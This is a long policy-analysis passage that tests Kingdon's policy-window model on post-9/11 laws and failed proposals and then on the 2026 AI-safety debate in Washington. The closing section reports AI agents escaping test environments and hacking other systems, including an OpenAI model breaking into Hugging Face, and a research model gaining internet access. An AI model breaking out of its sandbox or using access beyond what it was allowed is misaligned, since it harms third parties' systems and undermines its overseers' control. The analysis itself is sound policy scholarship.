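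Negotiators could not agree before the election. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued that the Senate's plan could interfere with military commanders' access to the intelligence they needed in battle. Bush called congressional leaders in late October, with little effect. Two days after his reelection, he named the bill first among his goals, but House Republicans held it up for another month. In the end, according to Van Hook, staff members searched a thesaurus for a word that would protect the defense secretary's authority without giving him a veto. They settled on a promise that the new director's powers would "not abrogate" those of cabinet departments. The House passed the final text by 336 to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2, and Bush signed it on December 17, 2004.

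The compromise weakened the proposal. The defense secretary kept control of the National Security Agency and two other large intelligence agencies. The Senate gave up its plan to publish the total intelligence budget and accepted limits on the director's power to move money and staff. Collins had warned in September that anything less than strong authority risked "creating another level of bureaucracy". In 2008 Senator John Warner told Michael McConnell, the director at the time, that he lacked the direct authority over agency heads that senators had meant to give the director, and McConnell agreed.

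The three-year delay gave opponents time to organize, but Congress might have deferred to the Pentagon even more in 2001, when the country was starting a war. The delay also gave reformers a second intelligence failure to cite. Investigators had found none of the weapons of mass destruction that the government had said were in Iraq, and their final report came out on the day of the Senate vote.

### Federal standards for driver's licenses

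Each state sets its own rules for driver's licenses, which Americans also use as their main form of identification. In 1996, Congress barred federal agencies from accepting a state's licenses as identification unless the state put Social Security numbers on them or checked the numbers with the government. Critics called this a step toward a national identity card. Congress blocked funding for the rules, then repealed the requirement in its transportation spending law for 2000. The Congressional Research Service report *The REAL ID Act of 2005* says that before the September 11 attacks, a bill to discourage national standards had support from both parties and looked likely to pass.

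Legislative text for license standards therefore existed in 2001, but Congress had just abandoned it. The attacks gave supporters a new argument, and they concentrated on state licenses because a national identity card remained unpopular. The 9/11 Commission backed federal standards in 2004. It reported that all but one of the hijackers had obtained some form of American identification, in some cases by fraud.

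Congress included license standards in the intelligence law that December, but left the Transportation Department to write the rules through negotiated rulemaking, in which state officials and other affected groups help draft them. States would continue to decide who could have a license. James Sensenbrenner, the House Judiciary chairman, had wanted Congress to set the standards itself and to stop states from giving standard licenses to illegal immigrants. House leaders feared that his supporters would defeat the intelligence bill, so they promised to attach his provisions to a must-pass bill early in the next Congress.

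Randolph's *Collaborative Versus Prescriptive Legislating and Rulemaking* traces how they kept the promise. Sensenbrenner introduced the REAL ID Act on January 26, 2005, less than six weeks after Bush signed the intelligence law. None of the three House committees responsible for it held a hearing. The House passed it 261 to 161 in February after 100 minutes of general debate. In March, House leaders attached it to an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and for tsunami relief.

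The Senate left the provisions out when it passed the spending bill by 99 to 0. Negotiators restored nearly all of them, and the Senate then approved the combined bill by 100 to 0. Senators could not vote against the license rules without voting against money for troops, so these votes are almost no evidence of how much support the rules had. Bush signed the bill on May 11. In the final bargaining, states won the right to issue a lower-grade license that federal agencies would not accept, and they no longer had to share drivers' data with Canada and Mexico. But they lost the negotiated rulemaking that Congress had promised them five months earlier.

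Sensenbrenner told the House that, under his bill, the hijacker Mohamed Atta's Florida license would have expired with his visa in July 2001, so he could not have used it to board a plane. Atta could have shown a passport instead, but the argument was still useful, as a flawed argument had been for airport screening.

Ni and Ho (2008), in *A Quiet Revolution or a Flashy Blip?*, use Kingdon's model to explain how the act passed after decades of stalemate. They point to the gradual development of reform ideas, the change in the national mood after the attacks, and the Bush administration's legislative tactics. They also stress the role of policy entrepreneurs in a crisis. Randolph's chronology suggests that the most important entrepreneur was Sensenbrenner, in Congress. He had vowed to raise the issue "relentlessly", and the White House endorsed his bill only two weeks after he introduced it.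 Some commentators thought it did so because he could obstruct Bush's plan for guest-worker visas.

Ni and Ho also ask whether reforms passed this way last. State organizations estimated that REAL ID would cost more than $11 billion over five years, almost a hundred times the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $120 million. By June 2008, a month after the original deadline, 20 states had adopted laws or resolutions opting out, according to Reason's *Who Killed Real ID?*. The government kept postponing enforcement, and airports did not begin applying the rule until May 2025, according to WBHM's *Twenty years later, the REAL ID deadline is here*. The law lasted, but states that had been denied a part in writing it delayed its enforcement for years.

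### Commissions, elections and vehicles

| Proposal | Main obstacle in 2001 | What reopened the window | From the attacks to the law | From the reopening to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security department | Bush preferred a White House office | Pressure from Congress and Bush's reversal, June 2002 | 14 months | 6 months |
| National intelligence director | The Pentagon's interests; no agreed text | 9/11 Commission report, July 2004 | 39 months | 5 months |
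| Strict license standards | Fear of a national identity card | 9/11 Commission report, then a spending bill in 2005 | 44 months | 10 months |

Most of the delay came before the policy windows reopened. Congress then took five to ten months to pass the laws, much longer than it took for the PATRIOT Act but less than the seventeen months it took to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

A commission can reopen a window because its report makes news and advocates know roughly when to expect it. They can have a bill ready, as Harman did, and find allies before the report comes out. But a report alone is not enough, as the Hart–Rudman Commission found. The 9/11 Commission also had a disaster to explain, and it published its findings during a presidential campaign.

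The campaign made both candidates take a position on the director, but Congress passed no law before the vote. It completed both the homeland security law and the intelligence law in the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Before an election, a party may gain more from a dispute than from settling it. Afterward, the party has less reason to prolong it, and unfinished bills are about to expire. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that advocates should keep their negotiators and draft text ready after election day.

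Attaching a proposal to a larger bill can get it through a chamber that would probably not pass it alone, as happened when REAL ID was added to the spending bill. The homeland security bill did much the same for the civil service changes. The first driver's license standards became law as part of the intelligence bill, but its sponsors were able to drop the stricter standards only by promising to attach them to another bill.

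Waiting hurt each proposal differently. The homeland security plan grew beyond its limited scope, the intelligence director lost powers, and the states lost their part in writing the license rules. The bargaining mattered more than the length of the delay. The Pentagon's allies in the House were able to weaken the intelligence bill because they could stop it. Federal unions lost their leverage with the 2002 election, and the states lost theirs when House leaders tied the license rules to money for the troops.

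## Ready proposals that failed, and how well the model explains the record

Studying only enacted laws makes preparation seem more powerful than it is. The homeland security department, the intelligence director and the license standards all eventually passed, but other ideas promoted after the attacks did not. Five of the best known were government access to encrypted messages, a national identity card, security rules for chemical plants, a second PATRIOT Act, and a package of tax cuts and benefits to revive the economy. Some were far readier than others; the identity card never had a serious bill, while the economic package had one in each chamber.

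### Government access to encrypted messages

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the Justice Department wanted investigators to have guaranteed access to such messages with a court order. One method was key escrow, in which a trusted body stores a copy of every key. The government first promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the National Security Agency, but cryptographers found that users could easily block its built-in access for investigators, according to Reason. A 1997 bill died after technology companies told politicians that ordinary web browsers now contained encryption. In January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most export limits on strong encryption and got no guarantee of access in return.

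Judd Gregg of New Hampshire tried to revive the idea on September 13, 2001. He was helping to manage the funding bill to which the Senate added Hatch's surveillance amendment that evening. He could have tried to amend it too, but he had no text to add. In a speech the next week, *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (Gregg, 2001), he told senators that his subcommittee had heard for four years that encryption was the FBI's biggest worry in monitoring terrorists. He wanted to use access to the American market as leverage to make foreign companies cooperate too. He said he had a proposal, but he gave no evidence that the hijackers had encrypted anything.

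His aide Brian Hart was franker with reporters. In eWeek's *Escrow*, Hart said that Gregg had not yet worked out how the plan would operate. Gregg wanted the Supreme Court to appoint a body to hold the keys, so that no sheriff could give one to a friend. Hart said the body might just borrow a key from its owner for ten minutes.

Gregg's aides thought he had solid support, but by early October no other legislator had publicly joined him. The Justice Department left encryption out of its requests to Congress. According to HITB's *New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely* (2001), a repost of a newspaper report, Ashcroft had opposed encryption controls as a senator, and former NSA lawyer Stewart Baker said Bush's officials would not repeat a fight they had watched the Clinton administration lose.

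The old objections were also still unanswered. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2001) argued in a letter to Gregg that any entrance built for the government would give intruders a new weak point to attack, while terrorists would simply use other products. It cited leading security experts who had judged that building such a system was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". On October 16, Hart said Gregg had no intention of introducing a bill (McCullagh, 2001, *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*).

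Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the most widely used email encryption program, thought a bill would have had a better chance if it had been ready right after the attacks. He was probably right about the Senate, which approved Hatch's amendment soon after most senators first saw it. But a finished bill would still have needed an answer to the security experts, and no change in wording could make a store of everyone's keys safe from thieves. The main objection to the new pen register rules was easier to deal with, and Congress did so by adding a phrase that excluded the contents of messages.

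### A national identity card

In a Pew Research Center poll taken days after the attacks, 70 percent of Americans favored a national identity card that citizens would have to carry and show to police on request. Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, offered to supply the software for free. The White House said it was not considering a card, and no one with power over a relevant committee adopted the idea. Congress stated in the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that nothing in the act authorized a national identification system or card.

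Support for a national ID card was only slightly below the 77 percent support for a federal takeover of airport screening, so public opinion does not explain why only the takeover passed. The chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee sponsored federal screening, while a software executive promoted the card. Conservatives and civil liberties groups had also spent years opposing anything like the card. Supporters of stricter identification turned to driver's licenses and eventually got much of what they wanted through REAL ID.

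The British government first introduced identity card legislation in 2004, and Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in March 2006, after the London bombings of July 2005. A new government repealed it in 2010, when only about 15,000 people had cards. *Freedom and Order* (Rubin, 2011), a comparison of how democracies restrict liberties after terrorist attacks, mistakenly lists identity cards among the measures that Tony Blair's own party blocked after the bombings, though Members of Parliament did defeat his plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge.

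### Security rules for chemical plants

Chemical plants looked like an obvious next target. Companies' filings with the Environmental Protection Agency showed that a worst-case release of toxic gas from any one of 123 plants could endanger more than a million people. In 1999, Congress had ordered the Justice Department to study how vulnerable such plants were to attack.

Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Chemical Security Act on October 31, 2001. The bill would have had the EPA and the Justice Department identify the most dangerous plants and require them to reduce the risk, in some cases by switching to safer chemicals. The Senate's environment committee approved it 19 to 0 in July 2002. Chemical companies then lobbied hard against it. They objected most to letting an environmental agency influence which chemicals they used, and they pointed to their trade association's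 voluntary security code. Several Republicans on the committee turned against the bill, and it never reached the Senate floor.

In *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems*, May, Jochim and Pump (2013) offer a general explanation of such problems that fits this case. They reviewed existing accounts of ten complex policy problems and put terrorism and the protection of critical infrastructure among those with weakly organized publics. Everyone gains a little from safer infrastructure, so few people have a strong reason to campaign for it, while the companies that would pay for it know exactly what they stand to lose. In earlier work, May and two other colleagues found that after September 11 each congressional committee concentrated on the part of the terrorist threat it already oversaw.

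Chemical companies were being asked to accept a new burden, whereas airlines had been happy to give up screening. Public pressure was also weaker because nobody had attacked a plant. Congress acted in October 2006, in a section of the annual homeland security spending law. The law let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for high-risk plants, but the department could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, such as a safer chemical. Congress authorized the program for three years, renewed it repeatedly, and let it lapse in July 2023.

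### The sequel to the PATRIOT Act

In February 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, published a leaked Justice Department draft that critics called Patriot II. The draft was a complete bill with explanations. The bill would have made it easier to hold terrorism suspects without bail, created a DNA database of people associated with terrorist groups, and lifted court orders that barred police from spying on dissidents.

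The Justice Department never formally proposed its draft sequel to the Patriot Act. By late July, a person familiar with the department's plans called the draft "dead" in the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*. Viet Dinh, who had overseen the drafting of the first act, had left in May. A congressional inquiry had just described how badly the intelligence agencies had handled clues before the attacks, which made some members of Congress reluctant to give them more power. Evidence of such failures helped reformers reorganize the agencies after the 9/11 Commission's report in 2004, but it was a poor argument for expanding the agencies' powers.

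The House had also begun to reconsider the original law. That month it voted 309 to 118 for an amendment by C. L. "Butch" Otter, an Idaho Republican, to cut off funds for searches that agents disclosed only afterward. The Justice Department called it the "Terrorist Tip-Off Amendment". The amendment never became law, but its supporters far outnumbered the 66 members who had opposed the PATRIOT Act less than two years earlier.

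Laura Murphy, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union, predicted that the Justice Department would try to slip its requests into other bills, and some did pass that way. The intelligence law of December 2004 made it easier to deny bail to terrorism suspects and allowed intelligence wiretaps of foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Both ideas had been in the leaked draft. Judging Patriot II only by its failure as a single bill therefore overstates how much of it failed.

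### The economic stimulus bill

The stimulus bill is the hardest of the five failures to attribute to a lack of preparation. House Republicans assembled a $100 billion package from tax cuts they had wanted for years, including faster write-offs for investment and lower taxes on capital gains. They also wanted to repeal the corporate minimum tax and refund some of what companies had paid under it since 1986. York recounts that the House passed the bill 216 to 214 in late October. Democrats wanted about $30 billion for unemployment and health benefits, along with billions for schools and tax credits for the poor. Their bill passed the Senate Finance Committee 11 to 10.

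The two parties agreed on one substantial item, a $300 rebate for people who had missed an earlier one that year, but neither would pass it as a separate bill. Democrats accused Republicans of using the attacks to help big business, and the White House mocked the Democrats' bill for including $220 million to buy bison meat, cauliflower, eggplant and pumpkins. The negotiators gave up on December 20.

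York argues that neither party wanted to hold up security measures because the public feared another attack. The economy caused no such fear, and the parties didn't agree about what to do, so each could safely return to its usual position. York, a conservative journalist, adds that this was good for the country because the stimulus was unnecessary. The explanation of the parties' incentives doesn't depend on that judgment.

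After the attacks, Congress readily approved spending that did not force it to choose between priorities. Bush asked for $20 billion in emergency funds, and Congress quickly approved $40 billion. Members had been preparing to fight over defense and education spending, but the extra money let them increase both. One legislator defended a $3.5 billion peanut subsidy as good for national security. The stimulus bill, however, forced the parties to decide whose priorities would lose. In March 2002, after both parties had dropped most of their demands, Congress passed a smaller law with faster write-offs for businesses and 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits.

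### Oklahoma City and September 11

Comparing different proposals does not show whether the proposals or the circumstances made the difference. The Oklahoma City bombing offers a cleaner comparison, because the government sought some of the same powers then as after September 11. The Senate approved wiretaps for more terrorism offenses in 1995, but the House rejected them in 1996. In 2001, both chambers approved them within six weeks of the attacks. Legislative text existed both times, so a lack of it cannot explain the first failure.

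Rubin argues that presidents and prime ministers drive the laws that restrict liberties after an attack. Public fear gives them an opportunity, and they decide whether to use it and how to describe the threat, within limits set by public opinion and political institutions. He tests this against two other explanations, that fear forces governments to act and that constitutional structures determine the result. His cases come from the United States, Britain and Israel. They include proposals that legislatures blocked and laws that leaders never sought, so his study is more informative than one of successes alone.

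According to figures Rubin cites, Bush's approval rose from 52 to 88 percent in 2001, and the share of Americans who feared becoming victims of terrorism rose from 34 percent in May to 58 percent after the attacks. Rubin also reports that 55 percent said they would give up some liberties for security.

In 1996 Clinton repeatedly asked for wider wiretap powers, but the House kept refusing. The bombers were Americans, and many House conservatives distrusted the federal agents who would get the powers. In 2001 the attackers were foreigners, more attacks seemed likely, and most House Republicans trusted a president of their own party. Rubin's theory can treat these differences as limits on the executive, but here they explain more of the outcome than the president's determination does.

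Rubin also writes that Osama bin Laden's earlier attacks led to no significant changes in legislation. But Congress loosened the test for roving wiretaps in 1998, soon after the embassy bombings.

Rubin disagrees with the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argue that legislatures are right to defer to the executive in an emergency because only the executive can act fast enough. He accepts that rescue work and military decisions may need speed, but thinks permanent laws on civil liberties usually do not. He says the year Congress spent on the 1996 act did not harm security. Nobody can be sure what a faster law would have prevented, but the extra time did allow Congress to learn what it was voting on.

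### Broader tests of the model

Birkland found in 2004 that policy change after September 11 relied mostly on existing ideas, which supports Kingdon's claim that solutions often come first. The finding is less useful for estimating any one idea's chance of adoption, because a study of what changed naturally covers adopted ideas more than those that failed.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested the wider belief that disasters lead to reform. They used reports that 85 countries filed between 2007 and 2015 under an international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each country rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The researchers treated the change in average ratings from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 as policy change.

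They then counted the natural disasters, such as floods, earthquakes and epidemics, that each country suffered in the first period. They compared the number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses with the country's own long-term averages. Countries that had an unusually bad few years did not improve their policies more than the others. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and it changed little when they allowed for income, starting scores or the type of disaster.

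Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their long-term averages. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all the countries, while Japan reported none, despite the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011.

Japan's score is also a reason for caution, because its ratings did not reflect a major change in 2012, when the government replaced the national nuclear regulator. The countries graded themselves without outside checks, and one important law barely changes an average of 22 ratings. The disaster database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, and many of those are too ordinary to count as focusing events under Birkland's definition.

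The study is strong evidence against assuming that a disaster will bring reform by itself. That is consistent with Kingdon's view that a disaster needs a ready solution and favorable politics to have much effect, but it does not confirm his theory, because Nohrstedt and colleagues did not measure whether countries had proposals waiting.

Two reviews published in 2016 explain why hundreds of other studies have not settled how well the model explains the record. Jones and colleagues, in *A River Runs Through It*, examined 311 journal articles that applied the model between 2000 and 2013, covering 65 countries and 22 policy areas, and found that researchers did not use its main concepts consistently. Cairney and Jones, in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that many case studies used Kingdon's terms without engaging closely with his theory or helping to improve it. If each researcher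 decides separately what counts as a stream or a window, the studies cannot be combined to test the model.

### Three objections to the model

The most damaging criticism of the model is that it explains events only after they happen. Once a law has passed, a researcher can usually find a problem that worried people, an earlier version of the solution and a favorable political moment. When a bill fails, the researcher can blame whichever stream looks weakest. Gregg's encryption plan had no text, no support from the Justice Department and no answer to the security experts, and a researcher cannot tell from the model which of these mattered most.

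Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event is a partial answer, because researchers can apply it on the day of a disaster. It can also give an unwelcome result, as when DeLeo and colleagues used it to exclude COVID-19. But the definition identifies only candidates. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that single events seldom open policy windows without earlier experience of the same problem.

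The model makes at least one prediction that could turn out false. If workable solutions take years to develop, then large laws that pass within weeks should be built from ideas with long histories. Most of the PATRIOT Act fits this prediction, but federal airport screening fits less well, because the idea was old but nobody had planned how to carry it out. It would be strong evidence against the model if Congress often passed detailed laws within a few weeks on ideas that specialists had never discussed.

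Critics also doubt that the three streams run separately. The same Justice Department officials described the terrorist threat, wrote the surveillance proposals and lobbied Congress for them. Jane Harman's stalled intelligence bill influenced the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, so the policy stream helped shape the event that reopened the window. The Justice Department had opposed wider sharing of wiretap evidence in 2000 but asked for it a week after September 11, so the attacks changed the specialists' judgment.

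Defenders of the model can accept all this if they treat the separation of problems and solutions as a matter of timing. Specialists had worked on foreign banks for years before terrorism became the reason to act, and the sponsors of the Levin–Grassley bill had introduced it in August, before the attacks. The record supports this weaker claim better than it supports full independence, but the claim makes the model less distinctive, since few people would deny that problems and solutions can develop at different speeds.

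The third objection is that explanations based on policy windows can be circular. If the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed, the window cannot explain why the law passed. Researchers need evidence of an open window that does not depend on the vote. DeLeo and colleagues measured attention to diseases by counting *New York Times* stories and entries in the Congressional Record, and researchers could do the same for terrorism. Polls can help measure the national mood.

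By such measures, the period after September 11 was a window even for some who failed to use it. Bush's approval stayed near 90 percent through December, while Congress passed two major security laws and dropped the stimulus. York dates the first open Democratic attacks on the administration's terrorism policies to late November, in hearings on military trials for foreign suspects. But these measures don't explain why the window was open for screeners and closed for an identity card with similar public support. Saying that each issue has its own window risks making the argument circular again, unless someone can say before the vote how the issues differ.

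### Six tests of readiness

The enacted and failed proposals suggest six tests that an observer could apply before a vote. The tests are new and not part of Kingdon's theory, and nobody has tried them on other cases.

1. Statutory text exists. Someone has turned the idea into a bill, with definitions and the necessary changes to existing law.
2. A sponsor with authority wants it. This can be a committee chair, a party leader or a department whose requests Congress takes seriously.
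3. Its supporters can meet earlier objections. They may be able to offer an exception, a sunset clause or some other limit that lets doubters vote yes.
4. It fits the apparent cause of the crisis. The connection has to be plausible to legislators at the time, even if later evidence weakens it.
5. An agency can carry it out in time. The agency has, or can quickly get, the staff, money and technical knowledge.
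6. A legislative vehicle is available. The proposal can join a bill that leaders already expect to pass.

The table applies the tests to four proposals that became law and four that failed. It leaves out the identity card, which had neither a serious text nor a powerful sponsor and would be an easy case.

| Proposal and date of scoring | Text | Sponsor | Objections met | Fits cause | Agency able | Vehicle | Result |
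|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen register orders for the internet, September 2001 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enacted in six weeks |
| Money-laundering rules, September 2001 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Enacted in six weeks |
| Federal airport screeners, September 2001 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Enacted in ten weeks |
| REAL ID, January 2005 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Enacted in under four months |
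| Access to encrypted messages, September 2001 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Dropped in five weeks |
| Chemical plant rules, October 2001 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Failed; weaker rules in 2006 |
| Second PATRIOT Act, February 2003 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Never introduced; parts enacted later |
| Economic stimulus, October 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Failed; smaller law in March 2002 |

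Predicting success for every proposal with at least three clear passes would have been right about six of the eight and wrong about airport screeners and the stimulus bill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone scoring these cases now knows how they ended, and some of the entries are debatable. For example, an observer in September 2001 might have thought Gregg a powerful enough sponsor, since he was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that funded the Justice Department.

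The sponsor test best separates the enacted proposals from the failures. All four enacted proposals had a sponsor with authority, and among the failures only the stimulus bill clearly did. But it had two sets of sponsors, who each controlled one chamber and wanted different bills. Meeting objections also seems to matter, but REAL ID passed without meeting them because its sponsors attached it to troop funding.

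The agency test is a poor predictor of what Congress will pass. Legislators approved federal screeners without a plan and REAL ID despite the states' warnings about cost. The test is more useful for judging what happens after a law passes, though its prediction for the screeners was too pessimistic. The TSA took over the checkpoints by its November 2002 deadline, but it hired more than 50,000 people instead of the roughly 28,000 senators had expected. The twenty-year delay in enforcing REAL ID showed that the states' warnings were better founded.

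The tests make one kind of mistake because they ignore the risks opponents face when they block a proposal. Republicans who disliked federal screeners feared that terrorists would strike another plane while they argued, but neither party expected voters to punish it severely for blocking the stimulus. The tests also ignore whether a proposal gives Congress anything to pass, so they would have favored the FAA's plan to certify screening companies, which had a finished rule and an agency to run it but needed no new law.

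## Washington's response to AI incidents, June to December 2026

The AI debate of 2026 is a fairer test of the policy-window model than the post-9/11 proposals, because people in Washington said whether they thought a window was open before they knew the result. Anyone who scores the post-9/11 proposals already knows which ones became law. The AI debate is only a partial test, since no AI disaster on the scale of September 11 has occurred. Between June and early December, President Donald Trump signed one executive order on early government access to new AI models and another that renamed the technology, and he reached a voluntary accord with six companies. Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time.

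### Voluntary testing, then a forced withdrawal

Trump's administration had mostly left AI companies alone. That began to change in the spring, after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The announcement helped inspire a planned executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Company executives were preparing to attend a signing on May 21, but Trump called it off. Fortune (2026) reported that he disliked the text and worried about losing the country's lead over China.

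Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that it was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. If that draft was the text Trump had rejected on May 21, he accepted it with hardly any changes.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies can volunteer to share a new model with the government for up to 30 days before releasing it widely. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer can ask in advance whether its model is likely to qualify. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for software flaws and coordinate repairs.

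Much of this was old. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of the order "a rehash" in a statement quoted by Eastern Mirror. He traced them to President Biden's 2023 executive order, bipartisan bills, and the last three annual intelligence authorization bills. Warner had worked on some of those bills, so he had a reason to claim credit, but he also welcomed the voluntary testing. His account fits Kingdon's claim that a government in a hurry uses ideas already in circulation.

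Ten days later, on June 12, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published in Lawfare in October, concluded that the administration now had a licensing system in practice.

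The framework for sharing models stayed secret. In October, congressional Democrats were still asking the White House about it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### Break-ins by AI agents

AI companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this break-in set off the latest push for safety measures.

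*The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in and that the company had ignored them. A legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco, arguing that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

The break-ins only partly fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. They were sudden and rare, and they revealed the possibility of greater harm. But the immediate damage was to computer systems, so television had no images comparable to those of oil-soaked animals after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. The public also learned of the break-ins mostly from company disclosures, which gave the companies some chance to investigate and explain an incident before officials had to respond.

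On August 18, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its own reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 28, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

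Supporters of legislation could argue that if a company was worried enough to stop work, the risk was presumably serious. But the pauses also gave opponents some evidence that companies could restrain themselves, and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that those who wanted to slow down should do so.

### Lehane declares the window open

On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover only the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models, and would require common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

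Lehane said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted, and he endorsed four California bills. The company had not previously supported some of them, but it reconsidered because of the recent jump in its models' capabilities. The Justice Department similarly changed its mind about sharing wiretap evidence in the week after September 11.

Lehane used "window" to mean both a political opening that might soon close, which was Kingdon's sense, and the time left to build safeguards before AI became too capable for existing institutions to govern. The two need not coincide, since politicians may be most willing to act after a disaster, when it is too late to prevent it, or may lose interest while the models keep improving.

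OpenAI was unusual in asking for rules that it would have to obey; chemical companies had fought the rules proposed for them after 2001. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons, since federal rules would bind its competitors and might spare it from complying with many different state laws. It supported the Senate talks on a bill more than any of its competitors did, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

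### The Senate draft and Kennedy's shortcut

The day after Lehane's essay appeared, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Three senators led the talks: John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

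Reuters obtained the main terms of the unpublished Senate bill from Senate aides and others close to the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

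Several bipartisan bills already existed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had one in the House that would require public safety plans and override some state laws for three years. But the Senate draft had more powerful sponsors, including the senator who controlled the floor schedule and the chairman of the committee that would handle the bill. In the post-9/11 cases, a sponsor with authority was the best sign that a proposal would pass. Thune and Klobuchar had also got a related AI bill through committee in the previous Congress.

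On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" for shutting down their models. This was a quicker route, but a single objection would be enough to stop the bill.

Under Kennedy's proposal, the companies would control the kill switch. A rival House bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy removed one obvious reason to object by giving the government no such power, much as Kyl and Feinstein had removed one in 2000 by making their counterterrorism bill largely a set of studies. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said he did not know whether anyone would object. He thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them. No kill-switch requirement became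 law.

At the end of September, less than three weeks after Lehane's essay was published, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The Commerce Committee would not take up a bill before the elections. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the elections and the start of the next Congress.

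### What blocked agreement

Trump opposed any law restricting AI companies. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them. He also called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves.

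Johnson mainly argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. This was a reasonable objection, but the Senate draft did not contain a moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been calling for a slowdown, and Lehane had raised the possibility too. Their warnings put AI on the agenda, but also let opponents argue against a more drastic measure than the one senators were discussing.

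Republican senators had little reason to defy the president weeks before an election. Several said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", but even he wanted the industry to write the first rules.

The supporters of legislation also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she was not part of the talks. Some AI safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason. Preemption had also held up oil spill legislation before 1989, and Congress settled that dispute by letting states set stricter rules. A similar concession would be harder to make on AI because a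 single national standard is one of the main things the companies want.

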